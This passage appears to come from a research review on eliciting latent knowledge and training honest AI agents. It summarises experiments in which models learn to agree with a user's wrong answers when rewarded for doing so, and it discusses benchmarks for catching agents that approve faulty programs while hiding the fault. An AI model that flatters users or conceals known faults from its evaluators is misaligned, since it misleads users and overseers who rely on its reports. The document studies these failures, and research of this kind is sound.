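A theorem about what training may find is less worrying if training tends to find honest agents. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews some encouraging evidence. Neural networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training, so they might learn an honest rule instead of imitating a flawed evaluator if the honest rule is simpler. In experiments from 2023, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its errors but copied others. Errors that follow a simple pattern, such as approving whatever the user says, may be especially easy to learn.

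Harris and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the damage. They gave a model one-digit addition problems with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model received a reward of 1 for identifying a wrong answer and a reward of s for agreeing with it. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing sometimes earned a higher reward. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. The final test described the evaluator as not suggestible at all, a description the model had never seen in training.

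Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% after training without the descriptions and 48.4% after training with shuffled ones. The nine training runs differed only in their random seeds, but in six the model learned to respond strongly to the description, while in the other three it kept its tendency to agree with the user. This is a small example of one strategy producing different kinds of agent, although the theorem doesn't apply because the feedback in training was deliberately flawed.

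The method seems to deliberately train what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, then have it simulate a better evaluator. People can check whether this worked for single-digit sums. For questions beyond any available evaluator, they would have to trust that the model had correctly simulated a perfect evaluator's conclusions.

Harris and colleagues explain ELK through the two reporters of the 2021 report and do not mention the theorem in their main text. Finke and colleagues, who include one of the theorem's authors, also cite the 2021 report but not the theorem. The formal definition has therefore not yet replaced the informal one, even in closely related work.

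### What a test set would need

Friedl and colleagues provide no test set. They call for benchmarks similar to Redwood's measurement-tampering datasets and for models with hidden knowledge. To derive a test set from their definitions, a team would have to make several choices that the definitions leave open.

A benchmark based on the formal statement would need questions whose true answers the builders know but the evaluator sometimes gets wrong, such as programs with planted faults. The builders would then divide these into training items on which the evaluator is always right and test items on which it makes predictable mistakes. The theorem requires both kinds but doesn't specify how subtle or common the test faults should be. Two teams could therefore follow the definitions exactly and get very different scores, as with the tests on prime numbers.

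The hardest part would be to establish what the agent believes. If it approves a faulty program, it might be hiding the fault or have missed it. The result on when honesty and truthfulness coincide could in principle settle this, because a sufficiently capable agent would have found the fault, but the team would need to bound the agent's regret under every shift and know the constant C. A more practical check would be to ask the same model, in a separate task, for an input that makes the program fail. If the model can supply one, it has the relevant information, though this doesn't prove that it used it when it approved the program. Mallen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by training their quirky models to know the answers.

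The team would also have to run the training many times, because the definition of a solution applies to a training strategy and not to a single model. Even if the true rate of dishonest agents were 14%, 20 runs would all produce honest agents about one time in 20. For a true rate of 1%, it would take about 300 runs to make an all-honest result equally unlikely. No finite number of runs can make the team certain, so a test set of this kind could show that a strategy fails the definition but not that it meets it.
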